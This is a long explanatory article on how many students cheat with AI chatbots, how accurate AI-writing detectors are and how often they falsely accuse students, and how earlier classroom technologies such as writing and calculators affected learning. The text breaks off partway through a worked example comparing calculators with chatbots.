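Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. One group agreed with an average of 1.82 harmless statements, about things like top grades and plans for summer courses. A second group, whose list also included a statement about cheating with ChatGPT, agreed with an average of 2.06. The difference before rounding gives an estimate of 23.7% who had cheated. Only 9.6% of the first group admitted it when asked directly, and they had reason to be careful because their university expels repeat offenders.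 Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used the same method in August 2024 on British undergraduates recruited online, and estimated that 21.9% had cheated with AI in the past year, against 8.9% who said so directly.

The secrecy makes the estimates imprecise, because most of the variation in students' answers has nothing to do with cheating. The true share could plausibly be from 10% to 37% in Vietnam and from 9% to 35% in Britain, so even the conclusion that many students lie when asked directly is less certain than the threefold gap suggests. Estimates for smaller groups can be impossible. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in their third or fourth year had cheated, 43 percentage points more than among younger women, which implies a share of about minus 10% for the younger women.

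*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called randomized response to estimate how many of 498 students at a European university had used AI in exams without permission. In a common version, each student secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 600 out of 1,000 students say yes, about 500 of them do so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the 500 who told the truth, so about 20% have cheated. Rismanchian and colleagues summarize the Vietnamese and European results as 20% to 34% of college students.

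A far larger survey, which used an indirect method, found a lower rate. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in Science in May 2026. According to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California, about two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all students, had cheated with it. Chirikov calls the figures conservative because students had to recognize that what they did wasn't allowed. He also says that a survey from 2024 already feels like something "from a past life".

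None of these estimates can show whether cheating has increased, because they cover cheating with AI, which barely existed before ChatGPT, and the researchers have no matching estimate of other cheating from earlier years. Rismanchian and colleagues add that the indirect surveys don't distinguish students who cheated once from those who cheat every week.

### What counts as cheating

Both Nguyen and Goto's study and Newton's let students decide what counted as cheating. Newton also asked the students he had questioned directly to describe what they had done, and their definitions varied. Of two who admitted cheating, one wrote "Write my stuff lmao" and the other had only asked the chatbot questions when stuck. A third had a chatbot write an essay plan, wrote the essay in their own words and said it wasn't cheating. Yet 85% of the students in the survey agreed that they knew their university's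 rules. Another 9.4% of those asked directly said they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. Counting them would raise the direct figure from 8.9% to 18.3%.

In the study of three high schools, most students thought a chatbot shouldn't write an entire paper, but many would allow it for getting started or explaining new concepts. Lavik, Ness and colleagues surveyed 426 students at the University of Bergen in Norway and concluded that they took a principled stance on AI, contrary to what many faculty members fear. These findings show what students approve of, which isn't always what they do.

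Teachers disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. One high school student told Lee, Pope and Miles about using AI to check finished math problems, and reading its solution when really lost. Some teachers would encourage this, but others would call it cheating if the homework counted toward a grade. Chirikov says rules at American universities range from a complete ban on AI to permission to use it even in exams. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week that schools often lack policies that separate cheating from responsible use, and he suspects students fill the gaps themselves.

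The rules can therefore change the cheating rate even if no student behaves differently. In the 2024–25 school year, 40% of the students surveyed by Challenge Success had used AI to revise or improve a paper, project or assignment. Depending on their schools' rules, anywhere from none to all of these students could count as cheating. Among British undergraduates, 25% have AI generate text for assessed work and then edit it, according to The Decoder's account of the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong. That is close to Newton's estimate of cheating, but there is no reason to think the two groups are the same people.

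### More cheating, or a different kind?

Pope told LA School Report that students are swapping one shortcut for another, and she thinks cheating has mostly changed form. In a Challenge Success study of nearly 30,000 high school students, 32.7% had copied someone else's homework in the past month and 32.8% had used AI as an unauthorized aid.

Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) gives some evidence that students are replacing some other kinds of cheating with AI. It compares surveys from early 2024, the 2024–25 school year and fall 2025, each with between 6,499 and 22,460 students. Students reported working together less often when told to work alone, and copying homework a little less often, while unauthorized AI use rose slightly. Other kinds of cheating stayed about the same. If different schools took part each time, that alone could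 produce changes this small.

AI can't have fully replaced older forms of cheating, though. The share of students who use AI without permission in a given month has risen from almost none in 2022 to about a third, and just as many still copy homework. Unless AI has mainly replaced something else, such as answer websites, students now cheat more often in total, even if largely the same students are cheating.

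Records of what students did also point to an increase. In the ALEKS data, unsupervised students became faster and more accurate only on placement-test problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot, and in the Chinese county most established AI users were outsourcing their homework. Not all of this breaks a rule, but the claim is about work that isn't the student's own. The AI-written admissions essays are less clear evidence, since some applicants before 2022 surely had help from people, which AI detectors can't identify.

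Students' impressions of each other are weaker evidence. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey, nearly 60% of American teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat very often or somewhat often. In a school of 1,000, fifty students who cheat openly could be enough for everyone to give that answer. One brother interviewed in Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It* said that a handful of students in every class used to cheat, and that now most students do so most of the time. He may be right about his school, but the article includes no count of how many students cheat.

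Pope's main argument against a large rise is that students cheat because they are overloaded, under pressure or bored by pointless assignments, and ChatGPT changed none of that. This may explain why the share of students who cheat has stayed about the same. But ChatGPT has also made cheating easier. Before, a student needed a friend who had already done the homework, or money to buy an essay. Chirikov points out that a student can now replace a night's work with something generated in under half an hour. The share of students who ever cheat has probably changed little, since it was already around two-thirds, but students probably hand in more work they didn't do. The surveys aren't detailed enough to show how much more.

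### Handing over a whole course

A student who cheats with a chatbot still has to paste in the questions and copy out the answers. Some newer tools remove that step. AACE's *Assessment in Times of GenAI* describes a browser assistant that answers quiz questions inside Canvas, a website where many universities run their courses. An AI agent that can operate a browser and write essays by itself could, in principle, complete an entire online course, including the quizzes and discussion posts.

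The number of students who do this is unknown. The Challenge Success questionnaire asks about using a chatbot as an unauthorized aid, so a student who never opened the course would give the same kind of answer as one who looked up a few definitions. But the opportunity is large. The British students in Newton's survey estimated, on average, that essays and other coursework made up 52% of their assessment over the previous year and unsupervised online exams another 28%. A course taught entirely online may have no supervised work.

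## Detecting AI-written work, and false accusations

If a course has no supervised work, teachers can judge who wrote an essay only from the essay itself. The best AI detectors have become much more accurate since 2023, when people who believe detection never works had good evidence. A detector's score still can't prove what a particular student did, even though some people treat "98% AI" as proof of cheating.

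AI-written work is harder to detect than plagiarism. Plagiarism software finds the page a student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, points out that AI-written text has no source to match, so a detector gives only a number, with no evidence a student could check or dispute. Goldbach used to build plagiarism software and now sells software that tracks how students write, which competes with detectors.

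### Scoring how predictable the words are

Chatbots write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, give the example of "the cat sat on the", which is much more likely to continue with "mat" than with "neutrino". Early detectors ran an essay through a language model and measured how well the model could have predicted each word. The usual measure is perplexity.

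Suppose that after "the cat", the model gives the words "sat", "on", "the" and "mat" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 (invented figures). To get the perplexity, the detector turns the fractions upside down, multiplies them and takes the fourth root, because there are four words:

(4 × 2 × 2 × 4)^(1/4) = 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the last word is "neutrino", with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is

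(4 × 2 × 2 × 10,000)^(1/4) = 160,000^(1/4) = 20

Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measured burstiness, or how much the predictability varies over the text.

But people write predictably too, especially in a second language, where they stick to common words they are sure of. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. For 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average was 5%.

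The researchers then had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share the detectors flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This suggests that simple wording causes many of the false alarms, although some of the rise could be correct detection, since ChatGPT had edited the essays. The experiment was also small, the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese website, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

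An early detector from OpenAI recognized only 26% of AI-written text, and the company quietly withdrew it because of its low accuracy. Turnitin at first claimed that its detector caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing. It later admitted that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory, and that false positives were more common when the software found only a little AI writing in a document.

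### Detectors trained on examples

Many newer detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect large numbers of texts by people and by chatbots, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network can use any pattern that helps, not only predictable wording. Pangram, one of these detectors, also uses hard-negative mining, in which the developers find human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI-written, add them to the training examples and train it again.

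*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and on matching texts by four AI models. The texts ranged from news articles and novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested June 2026 versions of the same commercial detectors on 495 passages that established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before ChatGPT. It also tested them on 297 passages that three newer AI models wrote in response to simple requests. The ranges in the table run from the best to the worst result across types of text and AI models.

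| Detector | False positives, Jabarian and Imas | Missed AI texts, Jabarian and Imas | False positives, Epoch AI | Missed AI texts, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | not tested | not tested |

The claim that detection never works is therefore out of date, at least for texts that a chatbot wrote entirely. Epoch AI found that detectors miss more when the AI imitates a particular author. The results for RoBERTa, a classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, also show that training alone doesn't make a detector good.

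Both tests probably make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in a classroom, and neither included student essays. For each detector and type of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff score that worked best on the texts they were testing. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a teacher would have no way to find the right one for lab reports. Epoch AI avoided this problem by using the default settings and found no errors in 495 passages, but a detector with a true error rate of 0.6% would still make no errors in a test of that size about 5% of the time.

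The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are closer to student work. Among applicants who wrote before ChatGPT was released, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one of five essays for 0.8%, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. International applicants and those who had taken an English test were no more likely to be wrongly flagged. The Middlebury experiment is less reassuring. Its detector classed 7% of the text from the group without AI as AI-generated, and people had probably written nearly all of that 7%.

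Less accurate detectors still put second-language writers at risk. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four detectors that score word predictability flagged nearly every manuscript, and two trained classifiers flagged about 90%. Four others flagged less than 1%. A detector that flags everything may have a cutoff meant for a different kind of text, but that doesn't help a falsely accused student. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and the study didn't include the leading commercial detectors.

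The same study compared manuscripts before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. One detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% after editing, and another's fell from 17% to 8%. So even legitimate help with language can change whether a detector flags a person's writing as AI-generated.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers, but warns that most struggle with essays written jointly by a person and a chatbot. This is a serious weakness because many students edit AI text or have a chatbot rewrite their own. The careers website Academic Jobs describes a February 2026 test on 192 texts, including some essays by learners of English. Originality.ai was right 69% of the time and Turnitin 61%, and Originality.ai recognized almost none of the mixed texts.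 GPTZero and Pangram have a "mixed" verdict for such texts, but it is less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted it as a sign of AI use, the share of honest applicants with a flagged essay rose to between 3% and 12%, depending on the detector, its settings and the year.

### How many of the accused are innocent

A detector's false positive rate is the share of essays written without AI that it flags. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged essays were written without AI, which also depends on how many students used AI.

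Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays, that a chatbot wrote 100 of them, and that the detector catches 90 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 honest essays. The share of honest students among the accused is

9 ÷ (9 + 90) ≈ 9%

With a false positive rate of 10%, it flags 90 honest essays, and half of the accused are innocent.

| False positive rate | AI-written essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Share of the accused who are innocent |
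|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 61% (as for the TOEFL essays) | 90 | 549 | 86% |

The share of flagged essays that are honest also depends on how many students cheat. If a chatbot wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 9 of them and has a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 10 honest essays, so more than half of the flagged essays are honest. The same score is therefore weaker evidence in a class where few students cheat. The percentage a detector displays doesn't take this into account, so "98% AI" does not mean a 98% chance that the student cheated.

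Small error rates also add up over a degree. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in 500 and a student hands in 40 essays before graduating. If the errors are independent, the chance that she gets at least one false flag is

1 − 0.998^40 ≈ 8%

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools first decide how many false accusations they can accept and then set the detector's cutoff to match. A stricter cutoff protects honest students but lets more AI-written work through. When false accusations were limited to 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector they tested that could still detect AI text well. They expect such results to change as AI models and detectors do, and recommend regular public audits.

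### Can teachers tell?

In summer 2023, Scarfe and colleagues secretly tested the exam system at the University of Reading in Britain. They had GPT-4 answer questions from five online psychology exams and submitted 63 unedited answers under the names of 33 invented students, alongside 1,134 from real students. Markers flagged 4 of the 63 for misconduct of any kind, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. On a 100-point scale, the AI answers averaged a little over 5 points higher than the students'. They scored lower only in a final-year exam, where the researchers had submitted just three AI answers.

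The markers were grading exams, though, not searching for AI. The exam software had no built-in detector, but some markers ran suspicious answers through online ones. They had general instructions to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course or cited sources that didn't support the claims. The paper doesn't report how many real students they flagged, so it can't show whether their suspicions were more accurate than chance. Some of the real students may also have used ChatGPT.

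People who know they are looking for AI don't always do better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many such tests, describes one in which 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. By contrast, two readers of applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Experience with AI text may explain part of the difference, since Jabarian and Imas cite evidence that AI experts can recognize it well.

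Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays the officers suspected were AI-written, GPTZero had classed about a third as human-written.

An applicant can lose a place because of suspicion, even if nobody accuses her of using AI. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays that seemed AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for essay quality and GPTZero's result. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, although the program didn't use detectors. An applicant who wrote every word herself but sounds like ChatGPT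 probably sees a similar drop in her chances, and she can't appeal because nobody has formally accused her.

### Wrongful accusations

Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reported on a University of Houston-Downtown student who got an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work and won an appeal. A University of Michigan student sued over discipline for unauthorized AI use, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). She can't sue anonymously, so to clear her name in court she has to be publicly linked to the accusation. The lawsuit alone doesn't show that the university was wrong.

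Nobody seems to have counted how often students are falsely accused. Universities don't know which of the students they punished were innocent, and some innocent students presumably accept a lower grade to avoid a hearing. Some groups may face a higher risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. It also reports that Turnitin found its software flags non-native speakers more often than native speakers only in texts of under 300 words. In its guidance, the University of Kentucky warns of false positives in assignments that call for standard phrasing, such as descriptions of methods.

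Many universities have responded by giving up on detectors. Indiana University's business school doesn't approve them for use and calls them "highly unreliable", Goldbach writes. Vanderbilt and Johns Hopkins have switched off the detection feature in their software (Academic Jobs). Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that an AI compiles and a person checks, reported in August that at least a dozen universities had done so. Even the detector company GPTZero has said that its results "should not be used to punish students", according to Scarfe and colleagues.

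Some of the reasons for giving up on AI detectors are out of date. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* relies on the study by Liang and colleagues for its point about bias, and Goldbach repeated the 61% figure in November 2026 without mentioning that it came from a 2023 test. But Bowdoin also argues that detectors can give the same text very different scores at different times and that policing creates distrust. Better accuracy would not fully answer the objection about distrust. It also wouldn't give an accused student anything to check, so a score on its own remains poor evidence at a hearing.

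Ignoring AI use is also unfair. In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students, published research on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) summarizes it for the two organizations behind the project. Some students had felt pressure to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade, and many were frustrated that their universities couldn't tell AI work from human work. According to Goldbach, the research also found that students can often use AI in ways nobody can reliably detect.

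### Supervised exams, oral questions and draft histories

The safest way to know that a student wrote something is to watch her write it. The Office for Students now expects universities to have "secure" assessments, which in many cases means tests without AI (Times Higher Education, *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’*, 2026). Supervised exams need rooms and staff, and Scarfe and colleagues say they partly measure memorization and are harder to attend for students with mental health conditions or duties at home. A two-hour exam also can't test whether a student can research a question for a month.

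Teachers can instead ask students to explain their work in person, which shows whether a student understands her essay but not necessarily who wrote it. Goldbach objects that oral exams favor people who think fast and speak easily over those who think slowly and write well. Ten-minute conversations with all 295 students in the Reading study's largest module would also take one examiner about 49 hours.

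A detector could save teachers time if they talked to flagged students before deciding whether they had cheated. In the example with 1,000 essays and a false positive rate of 1%, a teacher would talk to 99 students, which takes about 17 hours, instead of all 1,000, which takes 167. Nine of the 99 would be innocent, and the teacher would still miss 10 AI-written essays.

Goldbach proposes that students hand in their draft histories, since an essay written over six weeks leaves a record of false starts and corrections. This fits the aim of teaching students to revise, and it gives honest students evidence in their favor. But Goldbach gives no error rates for judgments based on draft histories, and these judgments need the same testing as detectors. A student who plans on paper and types the essay in one evening leaves hardly any history. Recording how students write may also feel like surveillance,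 though Goldbach says it shouldn't be used that way.

Some teachers combine a detector with other evidence. In *A brief update*, Mills describes also considering what students share about their writing process, and sometimes meeting with a student before giving a grade. In fall 2025 the detector flagged many more essays than before. Mills suspected that an update to Turnitin had increased false positives, but a teacher who sees only the scores can't easily distinguish that from a rise in AI use.

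Accurate detection has drawbacks too. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle found that the detector worked, but student evaluations that semester were the worst since at least 2019. Reagle thinks that students resented the policing and want to avoid courses that have it. From fall 2027, the course will rely more on quizzes in class and no longer require well-written responses to the readings, so even students who never used a chatbot will lose that writing practice.

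## How fears and hopes about earlier classroom technologies turned out

Before chatbots, critics warned that writing, calculators and search engines would leave people remembering or thinking less, while enthusiasts expected film, radio and television to transform schools. A few famous cases can't show how often such predictions come true. But researchers later tested several of these predictions, and the results give some idea of what determines whether a tool harms learning.

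### Plato's objection to writing

People who compare ChatGPT with earlier inventions often start with Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 360 BC. In it, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful. He adds that they will read about many things without being taught them, and will seem to know much while knowing almost nothing.

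Thamus thinks writing is useful for reminding people of things, and Socrates adds that a text can remind a reader who already knows the subject. Socrates also compares writing to a painting, whose figures look alive but can't answer a question.

Socrates' argument that writing weakens memory and the fear about chatbots and homework both hold that when a tool does the work, people stop practicing and do worse without it. His argument that writing gives readers a false sense of wisdom matches the finding that people who look things up tend to overrate what they know. His complaint that a text, like a painting, can't answer questions doesn't apply to a chatbot, which answers questions about its own text. In that respect, a chatbot is more like the kind of teacher Socrates preferred than a book is.

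Nobody tested Thamus's prediction that writing would weaken memory, and by now it is probably too late. The Greeks had been writing for centuries when Plato wrote the dialogue, and nobody had measured people's memories before writing arrived. When psychologists began to measure memory in the nineteenth century, people who couldn't write usually also had less schooling and less money. A fair test would require teaching writing to a random half of a community that had none, then comparing everyone's memory years later without their notes.

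Thamus's prediction may well be right in a narrow sense, since few people today can recite a long poem. Most people would still say writing was worth the loss, because a person with a library can use far more knowledge than anyone can memorize. Whether he was right depends on whether we test people with or without their notes.

### Calculators

When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, math teachers had to decide whether students should have them. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974) reported a survey by The Mathematics Teacher, an American journal, that asked teachers, mathematicians and laypeople about seven statements. It didn't report how many people answered. Only 28% agreed that every seventh-grader should get a calculator. Some objected to the cost. Others feared that students' minds would get lazy or that students would use the calculator as a "crutch", the word Bastani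 and colleagues used for GPT Base fifty years later. One respondent pointed out that nobody carries a calculator all the time. Yet 96% thought calculators would allow more realistic problems and so motivate students.

In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the largest American organization of math teachers, recommended that schools take full advantage of calculators and computers at all grade levels, according to *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1985). Rothman (1986), in *Math*, described teachers, led by the textbook publisher John Saxon, protesting against calculators outside the council's annual conference with signs such as "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Two years later the council asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse calculators in lessons and exams. The request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting, as Mathis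 (1988) reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*.

By then there was a good deal of evidence on calculators. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports that compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same material without them. Hembree and Donald Dessart, who had supervised the work, published the results in a journal in 1986. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, did the same for 53 newer studies and published a journal version in 2003.

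Both reviews separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't. This is the same distinction as the one between assisted and unaided performance.

| Skill and period of the studies | Tests with calculators | Tests without calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, 1969–1982 | Better for weak and average students, no change for strong ones | Better for average students except in grade 4, where they got worse; no change for weak and strong ones |
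| Problem solving, 1969–1982 | Better for all | Better for average students, no change for weak and strong ones |
| Calculation, 1984–2000 | Better for all | Better for weak students and for average ones in high school, no change for the rest |
| Problem solving, 1984–2000 | Better for all | Better for all |

The fear that calculators would stop students from ever learning arithmetic was mostly wrong. Gains were more widespread when students could use the calculator on the test, but those tested without it usually did no worse than students who had never had one. ChatGPT also improves students' performance while they are using it, but in Turkey and in the Chinese county their performance without it fell.

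The one clear loss was in grade 4, where Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. That result may be due to chance, since a review that splits its results by grade, ability and skill will sometimes turn up a bad one, and Ellington found no harm to average students from kindergarten to grade 8. But the studies in the earlier review included few children in kindergarten to grade 2, who are just starting arithmetic, so that review can't settle the question for the age at which the fear is most plausible. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) quotes the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson, who concluded from a later study that children should first learn to work out answers on their own. After that, she found, calculators were fine even for basic multiplication facts. Saxon's protesters had roughly the same order in mind but wanted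 a stricter rule.

Both reviews mostly covered studies that added calculators to ordinary lessons, in which students still calculated by hand. A school that stopped teaching long division might have had different results. Ellington also found too little data to show whether students kept their skills over time. Osano (2026) writes in *Ascertaining Learning* that mental arithmetic did suffer, but cites no measurement, and the reviews mainly covered work on paper.

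*The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, looks at four meta-analyses of calculators and other classroom computing, including work by Hembree and Ellington. The gains were largest where teachers built lessons around the technology instead of using it for drills or checking results.

### Wikipedia and search engines

In January 2007 the history department at Middlebury College voted to bar students from citing Wikipedia in their papers, as Jaschik (2007) reported in *A Stand Against Wikipedia*. One professor had noticed several students repeating the same error from Wikipedia, according to History News Network's *Middlebury history department takes a stand against Wikipedia*.

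The department let students read Wikipedia. Its chair, Don Wyatt, said that many entries had good bibliographies and that students would ignore a ban on reading it. Neil Waters, who proposed the rule, wrote in The Middlebury Campus (2007), the student newspaper, that colleagues passed it within about three minutes. Under the rule, students couldn't excuse their errors by pointing to Wikipedia "or any similar source that may appear in the future", a phrase that would now cover chatbots.

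The vote drew national attention, and Waters got both hate mail and fan mail. He told The Middlebury Campus in 2011 that people had treated a ban on citing Wikipedia as a war on it. The professors had feared that students would repeat errors, as some already had, not that using Wikipedia would harm anyone's mind. So the episode is a poor example of a false alarm, although people sometimes use it as one. Teachers who forbid AI-written essays but are happy for students to ask a chatbot questions can be misunderstood in the same way.

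The fear about search engines was closer to Plato's. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colors in which words appeared on a screen. They named the colors more slowly when the words were related to computers, which the researchers took as a sign that hard questions make people think of looking things up. In one of the other three, which were about memory, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. When people expected to have the information later, they remembered where to find it better than they remembered the information itself.

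The result became known as the Google effect, and people now often say it failed to replicate. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one with colored words. They found a small difference in the same direction as before. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replications, chance would produce a difference that large about 45% of the time if there were no effect. A second attempt by the psychologist Guido Hesselmann failed too. According to *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, the original researchers hadn't supplied their materials for the 2018 attempt. Sparrow argued that differences between the experiments could explain the failure.

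Both attempts repeated only the experiment with colored words, which measured what people think of when they don't know an answer. They don't count against the finding that people remember less of what they expect to look up again. Hesselmann told Nature that Google effects are plausible but that research on them needs to meet a higher standard.

None of the four experiments measured school results, and people who remember less trivia don't necessarily learn less at school. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* describes a more useful finding for students, that people remembered answers better if they had tried to think of them before searching. Four out of five participants preferred to search first. Even a failed attempt to remember something can help people learn it, which fits the theory of desirable difficulties.

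### Computers at home

The fear was better founded for home computers. In Romania, a government program called Euro 200 gave low-income families vouchers toward a computer, about 35,000 of them in 2008. In a study published in 2011, the economists Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared children whose families fell just below the program's income cutoff with children whose families fell just above it. These families had almost the same income, but only those below the cutoff got vouchers, so the comparison is nearly as good as if the vouchers had been given out by lottery.

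A voucher raised the chance that a family owned a computer by more than 50 percentage points, according to *Home Computers and Human Capital*, a summary from the American economics research organization NBER. Children in these families got lower grades in math, English and Romanian, but did better on a test of computer skills and a test of reasoning with visual patterns. The researchers found little effect on behavior. They relied partly on the children's own reports of their grades, according to the two economists' summary on VoxEU.

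The same computer therefore looked harmful or helpful depending on the test. A likely reason for the lower grades is that children played games instead of doing homework. The loss seemed smaller where parents had rules about computer use and homework, though parents who set rules may differ in other ways. The Chinese county study raises the possibility that parents can also limit the losses from chatbots.

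Free laptops in Peru did neither much good nor much harm. One Laptop per Child, which gave students in poorer countries their own laptops, operated in more than 40 countries. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) studied the program in 531 rural primary schools that researchers had randomly assigned to get laptops or not. It found no significant effect over ten years on academic performance, finishing school or going to university, and some evidence that fewer students in the laptop schools moved up a grade on time. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* adds that when technology has helped in poorer countries, it often came with a structured program, such as extra guided lessons after school. The Nigerian trial of Microsoft Copilot was a program of that kind.

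### Film, radio, television and teaching machines

Enthusiasts have a worse record than critics. In 1922 Thomas Edison predicted that motion pictures would largely replace textbooks within a few years. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about 2% and thought film could reach 100%, according to *Computers Meet Classroom*, but he didn't explain how he had measured either. Aughinbaugh, an educator of the period in Columbus, Ohio, wrote that film "sets aside the difficult mechanics involved in reading and frees the mind for thinking" (quoted in Education Week). People now make almost the same promise about AI and writing.

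Benjamin Darrow thought radio would bring the world to the classroom, and in 1945 William Levenson, the director of a Cleveland radio station, wanted portable radios to be as much a part of school life as blackboards. According to EduTech Debate, President Lyndon Johnson hoped in the 1960s that educational television would make up for a worldwide shortage of teachers.

Teaching machines, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted in the 1950s, were closer to today's AI tutors. A machine showed a student a question, let her write an answer and then revealed the correct one, and she moved on at her own pace. Skinner expected students to learn twice as much in the same time. Kestin and colleagues made nearly the same claim about their AI physics tutor, based on an experiment, and credited the gain to feedback and pacing.

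In *Teachers and Machines* (Cuban, 1986), Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford University, attributes the repeated enthusiasm for film, radio, television and computers in schools to a hope that they would make teaching more productive, with students taking in more information for the same effort or less from teachers. By the 1950s most teachers used film and radio only occasionally. After a decade of personal computers in schools, Cuban summed up the result in Education Week in 1993 as "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins." The technologies that lasted were flexible tools that helped teachers do what they already did, such as the overhead projector and the mimeograph, an early copying machine that teachers used to make their own worksheets.

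These hopes mostly failed before anyone could find out how much students would learn, because teachers hardly used the machines. Edison was partly right, since teachers show a lot of video today, but that took decades and schools still use textbooks.

This history is a weaker guide to chatbots than it may seem, for both fears and hopes. Classrooms changed little because teachers decided what happened in them and could leave a film projector in the cupboard. Students, however, began using ChatGPT at home without asking anyone. A weak AI tutor may well go unused, as the teaching machine did, but students will use a chatbot that does their homework.

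### Is a chatbot like a calculator?

Optimists usually compare ChatGPT to the calculator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it "a calculator for words" (Rodriguez Louro, 2025, *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*). He also said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, though he called AI "a more extreme version of that" (Voinea and colleagues).

Much of the comparison between calculators and ChatGPT holds. Both take over tedious work and make students appear more capable while they have them. With both, the effect on learning has depended on how students used the tool, and the measured effect has depended on whether the test allowed it. In the worst uses of both, students skip the work they would learn from, as when a child divides with a calculator before she understands division or a student pastes a question into ChatGPT before reading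 it.

The difference lies in how much of the assignment the tool can do. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into three stages: the student gives the tool something to work on, the tool transforms it, and the student interprets the result. Suppose a recipe for 6 people needs 450 grams of flour and the question is how much 8 people need. A student with a calculator still has to work out that she should divide by 6 and multiply by 8:

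450 ÷ 6 × 8 = 600

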